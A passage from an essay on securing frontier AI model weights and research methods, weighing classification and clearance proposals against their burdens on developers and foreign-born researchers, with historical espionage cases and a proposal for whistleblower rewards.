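Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, wants the United States to treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Staff at the developers would need government vetting and clearances. He compares these models to nuclear facilities and cyberweapons. Although he has written books on the harm done by excessive government secrecy, he thinks these models warrant it, and he would leave most AI work unregulated.

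The burden on developers rises steeply with the level of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the first two levels of protection for methods add little burden beyond good practice, and that the third becomes noticeable. At the fourth, staff would have to report relationships, submit publications for review and work from approved places. At the fifth, no one could belong to more than one of the most sensitive teams, although AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas. These measures slow the developer's own research, and the lead that secrecy protects may last only months. The experts consulted for the study mostly agreed on the burdens and the benefits but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the burdens.

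Weights and methods do not need the same protection. Strict rules for weights would mainly affect the small group with access to them, which some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce to a few dozen people. Applying strict rules to methods would restrict nearly everyone in the company, including what they say at conferences and to friends. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. That seems the better choice because methods spread quickly anyway, at least until a single method is dangerous by itself.

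Clearance requirements would fall hardest on foreign-born staff, because the American government rarely grants clearances to non-citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Many of the others came from India and Europe. A rule that excluded these researchers would deprive American companies of much of their talent and send some of it to the competitors the rule was meant to hold back.

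American security policy has helped to drive a scientist abroad before. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist trained in the United States, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links. The authorities restricted his movements for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme and gave the state more than Ding could have. More recently, prosecutors under the first Trump administration's China Initiative charged a series of academics of Chinese origin, mostly without success, and the Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022.

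Suspicion based on conduct does less damage and would have worked better in both of the main cases. Khan asked a colleague to photograph secret drawings at his home. Ding uploaded hundreds of files, and months later he had a colleague scan his badge while he was in China. Colleagues are often the first to notice such behaviour, but they need a reason to report it. Veerman lost his job after he reported Khan, and Daniel Geiges kept silent about the Libyan order partly to protect his pension. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
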